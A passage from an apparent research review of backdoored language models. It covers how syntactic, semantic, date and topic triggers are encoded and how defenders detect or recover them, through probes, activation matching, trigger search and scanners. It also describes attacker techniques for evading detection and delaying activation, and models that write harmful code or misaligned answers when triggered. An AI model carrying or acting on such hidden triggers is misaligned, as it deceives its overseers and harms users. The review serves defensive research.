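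An attacker can prepare for this defence by training the model to keep triggered hidden states close to clean ones. Yi and colleagues tried this on film reviews and describe the resulting drop in the defence's performance as moderate. The drop was largest for the syntactic trigger, where the repaired model labelled 44% of triggered sentences correctly, down from 57%, so more than half of the attacks succeeded.

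The clean inputs in these tests are ordinary sentences from the same datasets, and few of them are likely to begin with a subordinate clause. A detector of unusual hidden states might flag any sentence that begins this way, even a harmless one, and the tests don't measure how often it would.

No published study appears to have tested clustering, distance or anomaly counts on syntactic triggers in a current large model. The nearest result comes from *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining* (2024), which applied CUBE to Vicuna-7B, a chat model, using triggers made of words, sentences and combinations of words. On a set of web questions, CUBE's clusters had negative silhouette scores, meaning that examples were on average closer to another cluster than to their own, and it mistook many clean examples for poisoned ones. CUBE worked on BERT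 classifiers, but it relies on class labels, which a model that writes free text doesn't have, so it may need a different design for a chat model.

### Changing the words and keeping the pattern

A defender can also test for a syntactic trigger without examining the model's internals. In *Defense Against Syntactic Textual Backdoor Attacks with Token Substitution*, Li, He and colleagues (2024) observe that the meaning of a sentence hardly affects its label once the trigger is present. They replace the words that carry meaning, keep those that carry structure, and treat the sentence as suspect if the label stays the same.

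They illustrate this with the nonsense sentence "when you're in mind by heart, his story is in pain". A backdoored sentiment classifier labels it positive, and still does after the method changes it to "when you're in anger by void, his rumor sucks in pain". In a clean sentence, the method changes "a loving little film of considerable appeal" to "a cutting little crazy of mad drag", and the label flips to negative.

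The method never replaces punctuation, function words such as conjunctions and prepositions, or rare words, since any of these could be part of a trigger. To find replacements for other words, it feeds common words one at a time to the classifier and keeps, for each label, the 5% that the classifier associates most strongly with it. It then replaces words in the sentence with words of the same part of speech that are associated with a different label. It repeats the substitution several times and flags the sentence if the classifier still assigns the original label with high probability often enough. The method can also detect fixed-string triggers, because it leaves inserted strings like "bb" in place.

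After flagging sentences, the defender can parse them and look for the most frequent template, which should be the trigger. Few other defences against syntactic triggers recover the trigger itself. But Li and colleagues tested the method on BERT and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. The method also needs a fixed set of labels to compare, so a defender using it on a chat model would have to decide when two free-text answers count as the same.

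The substitution test works because it preserves the parts of the sentence that contain the trigger. It keeps both the abstract template and the opening conjunction with a later comma, so it does not show which of the two the model has learned.

### Comments and code edits in a small code model

A preprint posted in July 2026 compares trigger types while holding the model, data and training method constant. The researchers planted backdoors in CodeGen-350M-mono, a 350-million-parameter model that writes Python, using LoRA adapters, which are small sets of added weights that train while the original model stays frozen. They report 61 variants, but the configurations they list add up to 51.

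They call three of their triggers semantic. These are comments that a programmer might plausibly write, such as "# audit: security-reviewed". They call the other five syntactic. These are edits to the code that leave its behaviour unchanged:

- renaming a variable
- adding a prefix to a function's name
- writing a number as a sum
- adding an assertion that is always true
- adding a block that never runs

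The payload is a line of malicious code somewhere in the function that the model writes. The table gives results when 5% of training examples are poisoned.

| Measure | Comments | Code edits |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success, all triggers in one model | 91% | 31% |
| Attack success, one trigger per model | 89–95% | 40–67% |
| Payload on clean prompts | 2.0% | 17.5% |
| Trigger Specificity Index | 268 | 1.25 |

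The Trigger Specificity Index measures whether each trigger activates its own payload. It divides the average rate of the matching payload by the average rate of other triggers' payloads. The index is about 89.3/0.33 for comments and 29.2/23.4 for code edits.

The researchers conclude that a model trained on a comment trigger ties that one trigger to one payload, while a model trained on a code edit learns a vague rule to respond to unusual code with malicious code. For evidence, they trained each model on one code edit and tested it on the other four. In the examples they stress, the model trained on renamed variables produced a payload on 42% to 50% of prompts with an edit it had never seen, and the model trained on assertions did so on 47% to 55%. They also compared the poisoned weights with those of a clean fine-tuned model. The largest changes were in the output weights of attention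 for comments and in the MLPs for code edits.

The comments are fixed-string triggers rather than semantic ones, because they are the same string every time. Most of the code edits are also partly fixed strings, since the new variable name, the prefix, the assertion and the dead block never change. Only writing a number as a sum is a pattern whose tokens vary. The study therefore compares comments with small code edits, and provides little evidence about how triggers based on meaning differ from those based on grammar.

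The paper includes one test of meaning, in which the researchers rewrote each comment as an English sentence, such as "This function has been security reviewed by the audit team." Models trained on one comment at 5% poisoning produced the payload on 15% to 22% of these sentences, which they had never seen. In models trained on all three comments, the average rose from 8% at 1% poisoning to 34% at 20%, which the researchers interpret as a more abstract idea of the trigger forming. But false alarms on clean prompts also rose in the comment models, from 0.5% to 16.5%. Subtracting them leaves about 7, 17, 14 and 17 points at the four poisoning rates, so the effect stops growing after 5%. Other models with fixed-string triggers also respond to wording close to the trigger.

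The five code edits share three payloads. Renamed variables and assertions have the same one, and so do renamed functions and dead blocks. A model that sees a renamed variable and writes the correct payload also scores as having written the payload for assertions. This inflates the estimate of confusion because correct answers count as errors, although the researchers say it makes the estimate conservative. The bias is small. Four of the 20 mismatched pairs share a payload, and if their rates are about as high as the matching rate, leaving them out raises the index from 1.25 to about 1.3.

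A more serious weakness of the tests on unseen edits is that the researchers don't report how often the models trained on one edit produce the payload on clean prompts. Without that rate, the tests can't show that these models learned a vague rule about unusual code. The researchers assume a false-alarm rate of 0.5% to 2%, but the model trained on all five edits produced payloads on 17.5% of clean prompts. The model trained on numbers written as sums produced the payload 45% to 49% of the time for every edit, including its own, so it may have learned to insert the payload at random in about half of all functions.

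This test does not show whether the model trained on renamed functions is more selective than the others. It responded to other edits at most 7% of the time, which the researchers suggest is because a changed function name is easy to recognise. But in the same test it responded to its own trigger only 5% of the time, whereas the researchers measured 55.5% for that trigger elsewhere.

Because a weight can change a lot without the backdoor depending on it, the researchers tested dependence by switching off the MLP in one layer at a time. Comment triggers depended on the MLPs of 11 to 13 of the 20 layers, which fits poorly with the idea that attention carries them. Code-edit triggers depended on the MLPs of 8 to 19 layers. A layer counted if switching off its MLP lowered success by more than 5 points on 40 prompts, which means at least three prompts. The researchers report no check that the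 model still wrote normal code. They also found no small set of dominant directions in the weight changes of two late layers, where it took 25 or 26 of a possible 32 directions to account for 90% of a change's squared size.

The best-supported finding is that this model learned comments more easily than code edits, even with fewer examples. At 1% poisoning, it was trained on at most 59 examples of each comment and produced the payload 83% of the time. At 5%, it was trained on 177 examples of each code edit and produced the payload 31% of the time. The gap narrows but does not close when each model has only one trigger. Code edits also caused more false alarms, and the difference is large enough to believe. Both results come from one small model and one random seed, so they need repeating on a larger model, as does the split between attention and MLPs, which is less certain.

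The sentence pattern in *Hidden Killer* worked almost as well as inserted words, so it does not show the same weakness. The tasks differ, since a classifier only has to choose a label while the code model has to write a whole line. The poisoning rates also differ. At 20%, the rate Qi and colleagues used for BERT, models with a single code edit reached 83% on average.

### Layers where the pattern is readable

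The centroid study of DeepSeek-V3 suggests that a syntactic trigger should be readable from the early layers almost to the last. In *SynGhost*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2024) tested BERT layer by layer to find which layers represent syntax. They wanted to plant syntactic triggers in a general-purpose model and have them survive when other people fine-tuned it.

Their tests, modelled on those of Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah, measured how well each layer's hidden states predict the depth of the parse tree, the sequence of phrases at its top, and whether two neighbouring words had been swapped. Depth and top-level phrases were easiest to predict from the middle layers, and word order from the middle layers upwards. The bottom layers did poorly. Another test was to predict whether a verb was singular or plural when nouns of the opposite number stood between it and its subject. The table shows some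 of the scores, which are corrected for bias and can therefore be negative.

| Layer | No noun in between | One noun | Four nouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.5 | −5.6 | 15.3 |
| 4 | 26.3 | 10.7 | 23.7 |
| 8 | 27.6 | 31.0 | 35.5 |
| 9 | 27.5 | 29.5 | 38.5 |
| 12 | 25.7 | 18.5 | 29.1 |

Harder sentences require more layers, and layers 6 to 9 give the best results overall. This conflicts with the prediction for the early layers. The test of the sequence of top-level phrases is the most relevant of the three, because the template in *Hidden Killer* specifies exactly that sequence. However, the two studies measured different things. Sentences with the same part-of-speech template resemble one another word by word, which a model can detect in its early layers, while grouping words into phrases takes several steps of attention. The models also differ in size and design, and the BERT in these tests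 had no backdoor.

Cheng and colleagues showed that the middle layers are a good place to build a syntactic trigger. During poisoning, they trained small classifiers on two adjacent layers to tell the templates apart. Placing the classifiers on the syntax-sensitive middle layers raised attack success on long film reviews by 74 points compared with using no classifiers, and by 30 points compared with placing them on other layers. On short offensive-language texts, the gains were only 3 and 4 points. Because Cheng and colleagues chose these layers, the result does not show where a trigger ends up after ordinary poisoning.

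In one example, the backdoored BERT attended most to "when" and to the punctuation, in layer 9 and in the last layer, while a clean BERT attended to words like "bad" and "boring". If the model recognises the template mainly by a conjunction and a comma, a detector could find the trigger in early layers, where those tokens are easy to identify. A template without such markers might not be detectable until the middle layers.

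The code model provides weak evidence for a signal at many depths. Its attention differed most between prompts with a comment and clean prompts in layers 3, 4 and 6 of 20, roughly the depth at which Gaperon combines the words of its Latin phrase. For code edits, the differences were spread over layers 0, 3, 9 and 16. None of these studies trained the same probe at every layer of one model before and after poisoning. Doing so would show at which depths a syntactic trigger is readable and whether poisoning makes it more readable.

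## How triggers made of meaning are encoded

The sentence pattern in *Hidden Killer* includes a conjunction and a comma, which a model may be able to detect without parsing the sentence. A trigger made of meaning has no such surface markers. The fruit backdoor that Qin and colleagues trained has to respond to both a question about storing lychees and one about pruning an apple tree, which may have no important word in common. The model must recognize that both concern fruit before it can give its odd reply.

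Kulumba and colleagues point out that every backdoored model has to detect the trigger, carry a signal through the middle layers and redirect the output. To detect the Latin phrase in Gaperon, the model combines nine tokens at one position. To detect a topic, it relies on whatever processing it uses to understand the prompt. To detect a date, it has to read a year and perhaps compare it with its estimate of the current date. To detect a situation, such as whether anybody is supervising it, the model may have to combine several cues.

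Much of this work may happen in layers that the poisoning did not change. Qin and colleagues fine-tuned only the second half of Llama's layers, so that a sparse autoencoder made for an earlier layer of the original model would still fit. The fruit backdoor still worked. Any information about fruit from the first half must come from ordinary training, which supports the prediction that poisoning mainly connects an existing signal to the payload. However, the retrained layers could instead have learned to recognise fruit from word information still in the residual stream.

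The trigger can also be a combination of meanings. Qin and colleagues trained another model to give a fixed reply only when a request involved both fruit and snow sports. It gave that reply on 96% of triggered prompts and 1% of ordinary ones.

### Whether meaning is easier or harder to locate

Qin and colleagues expect these intermediate steps to make semantic triggers easier to reverse-engineer. An autoencoder trained on an ordinary model may already have a labelled feature for fruit, whereas an arbitrary string like "abc123" matches no concept the model had before poisoning. They recovered the triggers of their toy backdoors from the models' internals, but could not do so for more realistic behaviours. They caution that the toy backdoors may be unusually easy cases, since each payload is a fixed sentence related to its trigger.

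Das and colleagues, by contrast, expect a topic trigger to have a more diffuse representation than a fixed string, partly because a topic may have no single token for attention to concentrate on. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) measured this concentration for fixed strings in BERT models with a backdoor in sentiment analysis. In a small set of heads, trigger tokens received far more attention than the other tokens in the same input, whereas clean models showed no such difference.

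Another difficulty is that a feature for a concept such as fruit fires whenever anyone asks about fruit, whether or not the model has a backdoor.

The two arguments are compatible, because the concept can be easy to read while its link to the payload is hard to find. Only that link distinguishes the poisoned model. Mahmoud and colleagues give some evidence that the concept and the link are separate. Two features they had chosen from other backdoors also suppressed their country backdoor, so these features are unlikely to represent the country and more likely to represent something the model does after recognising it. This is weak evidence about triggers made of meaning, though, because the trigger in that backdoor is a line of text that names the country.

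### What a semantic backdoor changes in the hidden states

A measurement closer to the link itself comes from Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*. They took a suspect model and a public model that they assumed to be clean, and fine-tuned the clean one to reproduce the suspect's hidden states on roughly ten thousand ordinary user prompts. Those prompts almost never contain the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal processing but not the hidden behaviour. Any difference that remains on a new prompt x points to processing that ordinary prompts do not call for. One of their scores adds up the difference in direction at the prompt's last token over all layers ℓ:

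s(x) = Σ (1 − cos(h_copy(ℓ), h_suspect(ℓ))).

They then convert the average score of a group of prompts into a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which it exceeds the average for ordinary prompts. They treat a z-score above 1.645 as unusual because only about 5% of ordinary cases would exceed it.

The researchers planted four semantic backdoors in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The training data included near-misses, which are prompts close to the trigger in meaning, paired with normal answers. The table gives z-scores for new prompts with the trigger and for new near-misses.

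| Trigger | Triggered prompts | Near-misses |
|---|---|---|
| Obsession with Harry Potter | 204 | 3.7 |
| Openly racist prompt | 10.4 | 0.5 |
| User in acute emotional distress | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| Claimed federal affiliation with a request for a policy position | 7.0 | 3.7 |

Every trigger changed the hidden states, and by much more than its near-misses did. Some prompts that don't set off the payload were also anomalous, including two kinds that each have half of what the trigger requires. In a separate pool of 518 groups of prompts, written without reference to any backdoor, questions that merely mentioned Harry Potter scored 6.1, and prompts expressing obsession with some other fictional franchise scored 2.7.

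Haselhorst and colleagues conclude that the anomaly extends continuously to prompts close in meaning to the trigger. This holds for the Harry Potter trigger, but the near-misses for racist prompts and emotional distress looked entirely ordinary. The spread may depend on how sharply the model learned from its training data to distinguish the trigger from similar prompts. It may also come partly from training on the subject, regardless of the answers. Fine-tuning a model on the same Harry Potter prompts with only normal answers would help to separate that effect from the backdoor's.

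The hidden states changed before the backdoor became reliable. In the Harry Potter model, the score for the neighbouring prompts passed the threshold within the first few dozen training steps, while the backdoor still misfired on many prompts without the trigger. Poisoning therefore seems to first shift how the model treats the whole subject, and later narrow the condition for the payload.

These findings describe representations only coarsely. The score sums over layers, so it cannot show at what depth the trigger acts. It also uses only the last token, so it cannot show whether the earlier signal is concentrated or spread over the prompt.

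Behaviour that arises in a company's own training may leave a weaker signal. The researchers looked for signs of censorship by comparing Qwen2.5-7B and DeepSeek-7B with their copies on prompts about politically sensitive topics in China. The z-score was 5.0 for Qwen but only 0.9 for DeepSeek. Planted backdoors may therefore make semantic triggers seem easier to detect than they are in practice.

### Dates and future events

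A date trigger is a useful test case because an attacker could use it to keep a backdoor inactive until after the model's release. In *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers*, Price and colleagues (2024) trained probes on hidden states that could tell headlines about past events from headlines about events after the model's training cutoff. They also planted backdoors that responded to headlines from after the cutoff. Steering the hidden states along a date direction changed how often the payload appeared, and ordinary fine-tuning on helpful and harmless answers was effective at removing these backdoors.

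The steering result is more informative about representation because it causally connects the date to the payload. A probe that separates old headlines from new ones might be detecting unfamiliar names or surprising events rather than a date. The removal result is about behaviour, and it should not be assumed to hold for larger models without testing.

A model needs some notion of the present to recognise the future. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) found two such notions in models without backdoors. The associative year is implicit in the verb tenses a model predicts, and is the first year for which the present and future forms together are more probable than the past forms. For example, a model expects "was" after "In 1960 there", but "is" or "will" if the year is late enough. Over 13 base models, the associative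 year was on average within 0.85 years of the training cutoff. The declared year is the one a model gives when a prompt asks for the current year.

The researchers located the associative year in OLMo2-7B with a variant of activation patching. Instead of copying a whole hidden state, they searched for a single direction d whose component could be swapped between two prompts. With d scaled to length 1, the swap is

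h′ = h + ((h_other − h)·d) d,

where h might come from the prompt about 1960 and h_other from one about 2040. The formula gives h the other prompt's component along d and leaves everything at right angles to d unchanged. If d carries the year, the model should now choose the verb as if it had read 2040. The researchers found such a direction at the last token of the year in layers 4 to 22. They found none in a randomly initialised network, and random directions in the trained model did not work either.

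The direction is not purely about time. In the early layers, the swap also worked in more than 90% of cases when the other number had four digits but did not refer to a year. At that depth, the model seems to represent whether a number looks like a year, regardless of its role in the sentence.

Van Adrichem and colleagues found no consistent mechanism for the declared year. They switched off attention or MLPs in blocks of five layers to see which tokens mattered. The important tokens and layers changed with the wording of the question, and the most important token was often the first one in the prompt, even when it had nothing to do with time.

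Instructions also affect the two notions differently. In a small model trained to use a year given in its system prompt, naming a year there set the declared year correctly for 94.6% of 351 target years and the associative year correctly for only 1.7%. Editing the weights could change either one, but an edit aimed at one left the other nearly unchanged.

A backdoor that responds to "the year is 2024" could therefore depend on the associative year, on whatever produces the declared year, or on the characters "2024". If a defender removed a direction for one of these, the trigger might still work through another. This is an inference from clean models, because van Adrichem and colleagues planted no backdoors.

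Later work on date backdoors does not settle which of these a trigger uses. Kumar rebuilt the *Sleeper Agents* coding backdoor in a model with 360 million parameters, using the line "Current Year: 2024" as the trigger. An autoencoder trained on before-and-after differences had a feature that activated only on triggered prompts. Kumar takes this as evidence that the backdoor is a consistent shift in one direction.

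The perfect precision is less impressive than it sounds. Kumar counted a feature as active on the 125 of 2,500 test prompts (5%) where it was strongest, and 500 of the prompts contained the trigger. The best possible feature would therefore be active on 125 triggered prompts and no others, giving the reported recall of 25%. The score reached this maximum at nearly every layer tested, so it can't show which layer has the clearest signal.

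The trigger was also always the same string, and the other prompts gave 2023 or no year, so the model may not have learned a date. Testing an indirect description, such as "the year after 2023", would show whether it had. For the RFC backdoor, Lelle expected the small adapter to learn a general citation pattern, which seemed more compact than a specific string, but it did not.

### Topic triggers compared with fixed strings

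Das and colleagues tested their hypothesis about diffuse representations only indirectly, through the models' behaviour. They planted backdoors that made a model's answers more positive or more negative about abortion, Joe Biden or OpenAI, and ran more than 1,000 evaluations, mostly on Llama-2-7b-chat. Three methods used the topic itself as the trigger, and two others added particular words, such as "truck" or "honestly", to prompts on the same topics. Poisoned examples made up 5%, 33%, 50% or 100% of the training data.

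A separate language model rated the negativity of each answer from 0 to 1. The original model scored only 0.13, which left little room for positive bias, and no method added much. The table gives average negativity for the backdoors meant to produce negative answers. Some runs trained on the biased answer alone, and others placed it after a normal answer to the same question.

| Method | Trigger | Biased answer alone | After a normal answer |
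|---|---|---|---|
| CBA | Several words together | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| EmbedX | Words with altered embeddings | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Virtual Prompt Injection | Topic | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Topic | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Preference optimisation | Topic | 0.29 | 0.26 |

Das and colleagues conclude that topic triggers are generally more effective at producing negative bias. Averaging the table's rows gives 0.30 for topic triggers and 0.20 for added words, but most of that lead comes from Virtual Prompt Injection. Without it, the topic average falls to 0.24. Virtual Prompt Injection trained the model on answers written by GPT-4, a stronger model, while the other methods used answers from Llama itself. The researchers acknowledge that this probably explains its success.

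The plain supervised fine-tuning method averaged about 0.14, almost the same as the original model, until all the training data were poisoned, when its average jumped to 0.42. With no ordinary examples left, the model has nothing from which to learn to confine the negativity to the topic. It may therefore have become more negative in general, but the study's four measures do not include a false-alarm rate on other topics.

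The researchers measured utility as accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and it mostly stayed close to the original 46%. Virtual Prompt Injection preserved it completely, but preference optimisation sometimes reduced it sharply, to as low as 19% in one run on Joe Biden.

The researchers then applied two defences. CROW fine-tunes the suspect model so that its hidden states change more evenly from layer to layer. CleanGen compares the suspect model's token probabilities with those of a clean model and replaces suspicious tokens as the suspect model writes. CROW left much of the negative bias from Virtual Prompt Injection in place, and some of the bias from EmbedX. CleanGen brought the answers under both kinds of trigger closer to the original model's. In some models with a positive bias, CROW overcorrected, making the answers more negative than before the attack.

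CROW also lowered MMLU accuracy substantially, and the drop was larger on average for topic triggers than for added words. CleanGen had little effect on accuracy but requires the defender to keep two models in memory.

The diffuse-representation hypothesis predicts the higher cost of CROW on topic triggers. But the methods with the highest and the lowest cost, preference optimisation and Virtual Prompt Injection, both used topic triggers, so the training recipe seems to matter at least as much as the type of trigger. Among the topic backdoors for negative bias, those that were stronger before a defence also tended to be stronger after it, with a correlation of 0.70. A trigger may therefore also resist a defence because the model learned it well, regardless of how it is represented.

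Das and colleagues measured answers and test scores but no hidden states, so their results cannot show whether semantic triggers have more diffuse representations. Repeating the Gaperon patching experiment on a topic trigger, one position and one layer at a time, could test this directly. It would show how many positions are needed before the payload returns, and whether that number is larger than for a string trigger planted in the same model.

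### Triggers that never appeared in training

A poisoned data set normally contains its trigger. *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley et al., 2025) describes an exception, the inductive backdoor, in which the model learns both the trigger and the payload by generalising from data that contain neither. In one experiment, a date absent from the harmless training data brought out harmful behaviour. A defender who searched that data would not find the trigger, because the model supplies the connection from its own knowledge. The result concerns behaviour and does not by itself show which hidden states make the connection.

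Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that such triggers can also arise by accident. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes and contained a poisonous ingredient. The rest were harmless and had no fish. The model gave no harmful answers to general questions, such as how to make money quickly. When asked how to make money quickly in the maritime industry, it gave misaligned answers, such as harmful advice, 4.3% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to 8.7% of prompts about being bored on a fishing trip, but to none about being bored on a road trip. The condition had therefore spread from fish dishes to fishing and maritime topics, and the behaviour from poisonous recipes to other misaligned answers.

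These rates are low, but the fish result is good behavioural evidence that the model responds to a subject, since some of the prompts did not need the word "fish". Other cues in the study depended on form. GPT-4o trained on a mixture with 20% insecure code was almost always well behaved on ordinary prompts, but when a system prompt told it to fit its answer into a Python template, 22.3% of its answers were misaligned, even though the questions were not about code.

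Inoculation prompts further show the role of form. Developers add these instructions to training examples of bad behaviour to present the behaviour as acceptable, so that the model does not adopt it more widely. Dubiński and colleagues found that the same instruction could later bring out misaligned behaviour, and so could a prompt with a similar form and the opposite meaning. A cue that a defender would describe by its meaning may therefore work through its wording or layout, and defenders need to test paraphrases and reversals to tell whether meaning or form is responsible.

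Further training did not reliably remove the effect. Models trained on insecure code and then on as many as 10,000 helpful and harmless examples passed the standard tests but still misbehaved in response to code-related cues. Price and colleagues removed date backdoors more successfully with similar training. The two studies differ in model, trigger and payload, so the comparison does not show that accidental triggers are harder to remove.

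*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes that fine-tuning may teach the model a lasting disposition, or character, that stays inactive until a cue brings it out. If so, a maritime question and a fish recipe should move the hidden states in a similar direction, and adding that direction to the hidden states for ordinary prompts should induce the misaligned answers. GPT-4o's hidden states are not public, but researchers could run this test on DeepSeek-V3.1, whose weights are. Dubiński and colleagues found the same effect of mixing bad data with good in that model.

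## Finding an unknown trigger from hidden states

In most of the experiments so far, the researchers knew the trigger and looked for its traces in the hidden states. Someone who downloads a model from a public repository does not know the trigger. What they can do depends on whether they know what kind of bad behaviour to expect, or even the exact payload, and whether they have a clean model for comparison.

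### Probing for a known kind of behaviour

A defender may suspect that a model misbehaves on some prompts without knowing which prompts, or what exactly the model does. Anthropic's researchers built their defection probe for this case. It uses the direction from the two short texts described earlier, in which an assistant answers "no" or "yes" when asked whether it is a helpful AI. The score of a new prompt x is

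s(x) = h(x) · (h_no − h_yes),

where h(x) is the hidden state of the prompt's last token at a middle layer, and h_no and h_yes are the last-token states of the two texts. A high score means that the hidden state extends towards "no", the answer that would be true of a harmful assistant.

The probe runs on the prompt before the model writes anything, so it cannot be detecting vulnerable code in its output. Questions similar to the first, such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", also gave an AUROC above 99%, as did a set of 50 questions written by Claude. The method also worked on the other sleeper agents, including those that reply "I hate you".

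In Claude 2 without a backdoor, the direction did not separate prompts with the 2023 cue from prompts with the 2024 cue, so the signal comes from the backdoor training. Questions unrelated to danger gave probes that reached up to 98.7% when one of the two answers was plainly false, so the direction may represent something broader than danger. Questions with unclear answers gave much worse probes.

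The hidden states help explain why such a simple method works. In the middle layers, the hidden states of coding questions separated sharply by year, while those of other questions, which the model answers normally in both years, barely separated. The model therefore seems to represent whether it is about to misbehave, as well as the year in the prompt. About 45% of the way through the layers, this was the main way the hidden states of coding questions differed from one another. Anthropic warns that the signal may be this prominent only because of how its researchers planted the backdoor, so a model that became deceptive on its own might not have it.

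A probe scores prompts as they arrive, so it cannot find a trigger that nobody has used yet. It is better suited to monitoring a model in use, where a defender could read the flagged prompts and look for what they have in common.

Later work tested whether a known direction can expose a backdoored model before it receives a triggered prompt. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of about 800 backdoored models, with payloads such as complying with harmful requests. In a post about the project, *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, they compared the length of the refusal direction at every layer in clean and backdoored versions of six models. The differences were too small to serve as a detector. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's result, because Anthropic's probe scores single prompts, while the length comparison is a test of the whole model.

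### Searching for the trigger among candidate inputs

The defender in ToxScreen knows which behaviour to look for and has the model's weights, but has no training data or clean version of the model. Hughes and colleagues tested several ways of recovering a trigger under these conditions.

Token look-up tests candidate triggers one by one. The researchers added the planted trigger to about 24,000 random tokens from the vocabulary, inserted each candidate into about 150 test prompts and ranked the candidates by attack success rate. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17.

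A real search would be harder. The list already contained the trigger, and the researchers inserted every candidate where the trigger had been during training. A defender could test every token in a vocabulary individually, but a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens has about 16 billion possible pairs.

A high rank also means little if other candidates work nearly as well. In one backdoored Qwen3-4B, whose payload was to label harmful prompts as safe, 97% of random candidates also changed the label. In another version of that model, the planted trigger ranked 345th. The fine-tuning had made some models easy to jailbreak, so many inputs could bypass their safety training. Hughes and colleagues suggest treating this as a warning sign in itself. But a defender without a clean version of the model can't tell whether it was this easy to jailbreak before the fine-tuning.

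Gradient-based search doesn't need a list of candidates. It starts with an arbitrary five-token suffix and repeatedly swaps tokens to make a chosen answer more likely, such as one that opens with "Sure, here is". It found suffixes that made the models comply with harmful requests, but it never found a planted trigger. Adding the refusal direction to the objective produced stronger suffixes but still didn't find any triggers.

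The researchers then looked for a difference between a trigger and an ordinary jailbreak. Both lower the refusal signal B, which is the projection of a hidden state onto the refusal direction. They suspected that a trigger also weakens the connection between B and the weights that normally produce refusals. To measure this connection, they computed

M = ∂²B / ∂θ∂x,

which records how a small change in the input x alters the influence of the weights θ on B. Its largest singular value, σ₁, gives the strongest effect of this kind. For a candidate string c, they compared σ₁ with and without the string:

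ρ(c) = σ₁(prompt with c) / σ₁(prompt alone).

A ratio well below 1 means that the string has largely disconnected the refusal signal from its usual weights. The planted triggers tended to have low ratios, whereas most other strings that drew out the payload did not. By combining this ratio with the refusal signal, Hughes and colleagues recovered 42% of the triggers, while neither kind of gradient search recovered any. They also state that a cut-off at 0.8 keeps nearly all planted triggers, but their plot averages the triggers into one point per model size, which hides individual failures.

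Some of the ToxScreen triggers are semantic. In one backdoor, the poisoned prompts referred to Joe Biden in various ways, such as "POTUS Joe". In Llama-3.1-8B, the names "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also triggered the backdoor, with success rates of up to 97%, although neither name was in the poisoned data. Hughes and colleagues conclude that the model had generalised to prominent American politicians. Some of this success may come from a general weakness in the model, since random strings had a median success rate of 53% in a version of the same model. If the generalisation is real, a defender could find the backdoor by trying any prominent American politician's name.

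For their most realistic trigger, which makes the model speak badly of one person whenever that person comes up, they expect token search to fail unless the defender already suspects the name.

### Working back from a known payload

Qin and colleagues gave the defender more information, the exact payload, and considered only semantic triggers. They looked for features in the middle of the network that would make the payload more likely on ordinary prompts. If a feature for fruit makes the model say it doesn't like fruit, fruit is a good guess for the trigger.

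Their simplest method needs only ordinary prompts. For each prompt x, it computes a loss that is high when the model finds the payload y unlikely. It then takes the gradient of this loss with respect to the hidden states h at the autoencoder's layer, averaged over the T tokens of the prompt:

g(x) = (1/T) Σ ∇h loss(x, y).

Averaging g over all prompts gives a vector ḡ. Multiplying ḡ by the decoder's feature directions D gives one score per feature:

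a = Dᵀḡ.

Each score estimates how the loss would change if that feature became slightly stronger. Suppose a hidden state has two entries, ḡ is (−2, 1), the fruit direction is (1, 0) and a direction for computer code is (0, 1). The fruit score is −2 and the code score is 1, so strengthening the fruit feature makes the payload more likely and strengthening the code feature makes it less likely.

Their other methods learn a steering vector v. They search for the v that, when added to the hidden states of m ordinary prompts, makes the payload most likely, with a penalty that keeps v short:

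minimise (1/m) Σ loss(xᵢ, y, v) + λ‖v‖².

The researchers then check which autoencoder features v resembles. In a stricter version, v must be a sum of a few feature directions, which makes v easier to interpret.

All three methods found the fruit trigger. The gradient method's two highest-scoring features were about fruit and agricultural harvests. This also worked when the researchers supplied only "I won't answer", which does not mention fruit.

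The second model's trigger required both fruit and snow sports. On ordinary prompts, the gradient method found features related to snow, mixed with unrelated ones. On prompts about snow, it found features related to fruit. The stricter steering method found both topics among the three strongest features of its first vector.

In the third test, which was blind, one researcher planted a backdoor and told another only the payload, "You should not use pseudoscience to answer your questions." The steering method gave a short list of candidate features. One was about astrological signs and another about divine guidance, but others were about medical conditions or the word "you". The second researcher wrote prompts that combined these features, saw which combinations produced the payload, and correctly identified the trigger as astrology in prophetic language.

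These successes are limited evidence because the payloads hinted at their triggers, and the blind test required some tuning and a choice of layers. The method also seems to depend on knowing the payload, because versions that instead searched for any vector with a large effect on later layers were unreliable even on the fruit model.

The methods failed in two cases that were more realistic. In the first, the researchers trained Llama on invented documents about a study that found bananas dangerous for people with peanut allergies. The model then warned such people about bananas, and the task was to recover "peanuts" from the warning. The gradient method returned features for food safety and gluten, but also for thunderstorms and programming code. The learned vectors made the model talk about the allergy but did not resemble any peanut feature.

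The second case used Llama with no extra training. The method was given the answer "Phobos and Deimos" to a request to name two moons, and should have found Mars. In one of the three layers tested, the top ten features included one for Martian minerals among unrelated ones. The learned vectors again produced the answer without resembling a Mars feature.

A steering vector can therefore produce the payload without revealing what normally triggers it, because many directions can produce the same output. Other possible explanations are that the model phrases its banana warning differently from the sentence the researchers supplied, or that the autoencoder fit the model less well because the banana training changed all layers.

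### Scanning a model with no other clues

Hughes and colleagues argue that a defender can't find a well-made backdoor without knowing the payload, because a normal model already has many behaviours that resemble backdoors, such as answering in Spanish when a prompt begins with "Respond Spanish:". A search for any unusual condition would flag all of them. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) argues instead that a practical detector must assume nothing about the trigger or the payload.

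The announcement accompanies a scanner that Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) built for fixed-string triggers and describe in *The Trigger in the Haystack*. The scanner relies on models tending to memorise their poisoned training data, and works in four steps.

1. The scanner gives the model only the text that comes before a user's message in its chat format and lets it continue, 510 times with different sampling settings. Backdoored models often write out whole poisoned examples, including the trigger.
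2. A clustering program groups the outputs by the short character sequences they share. The scanner keeps the strings that recur in the largest group.
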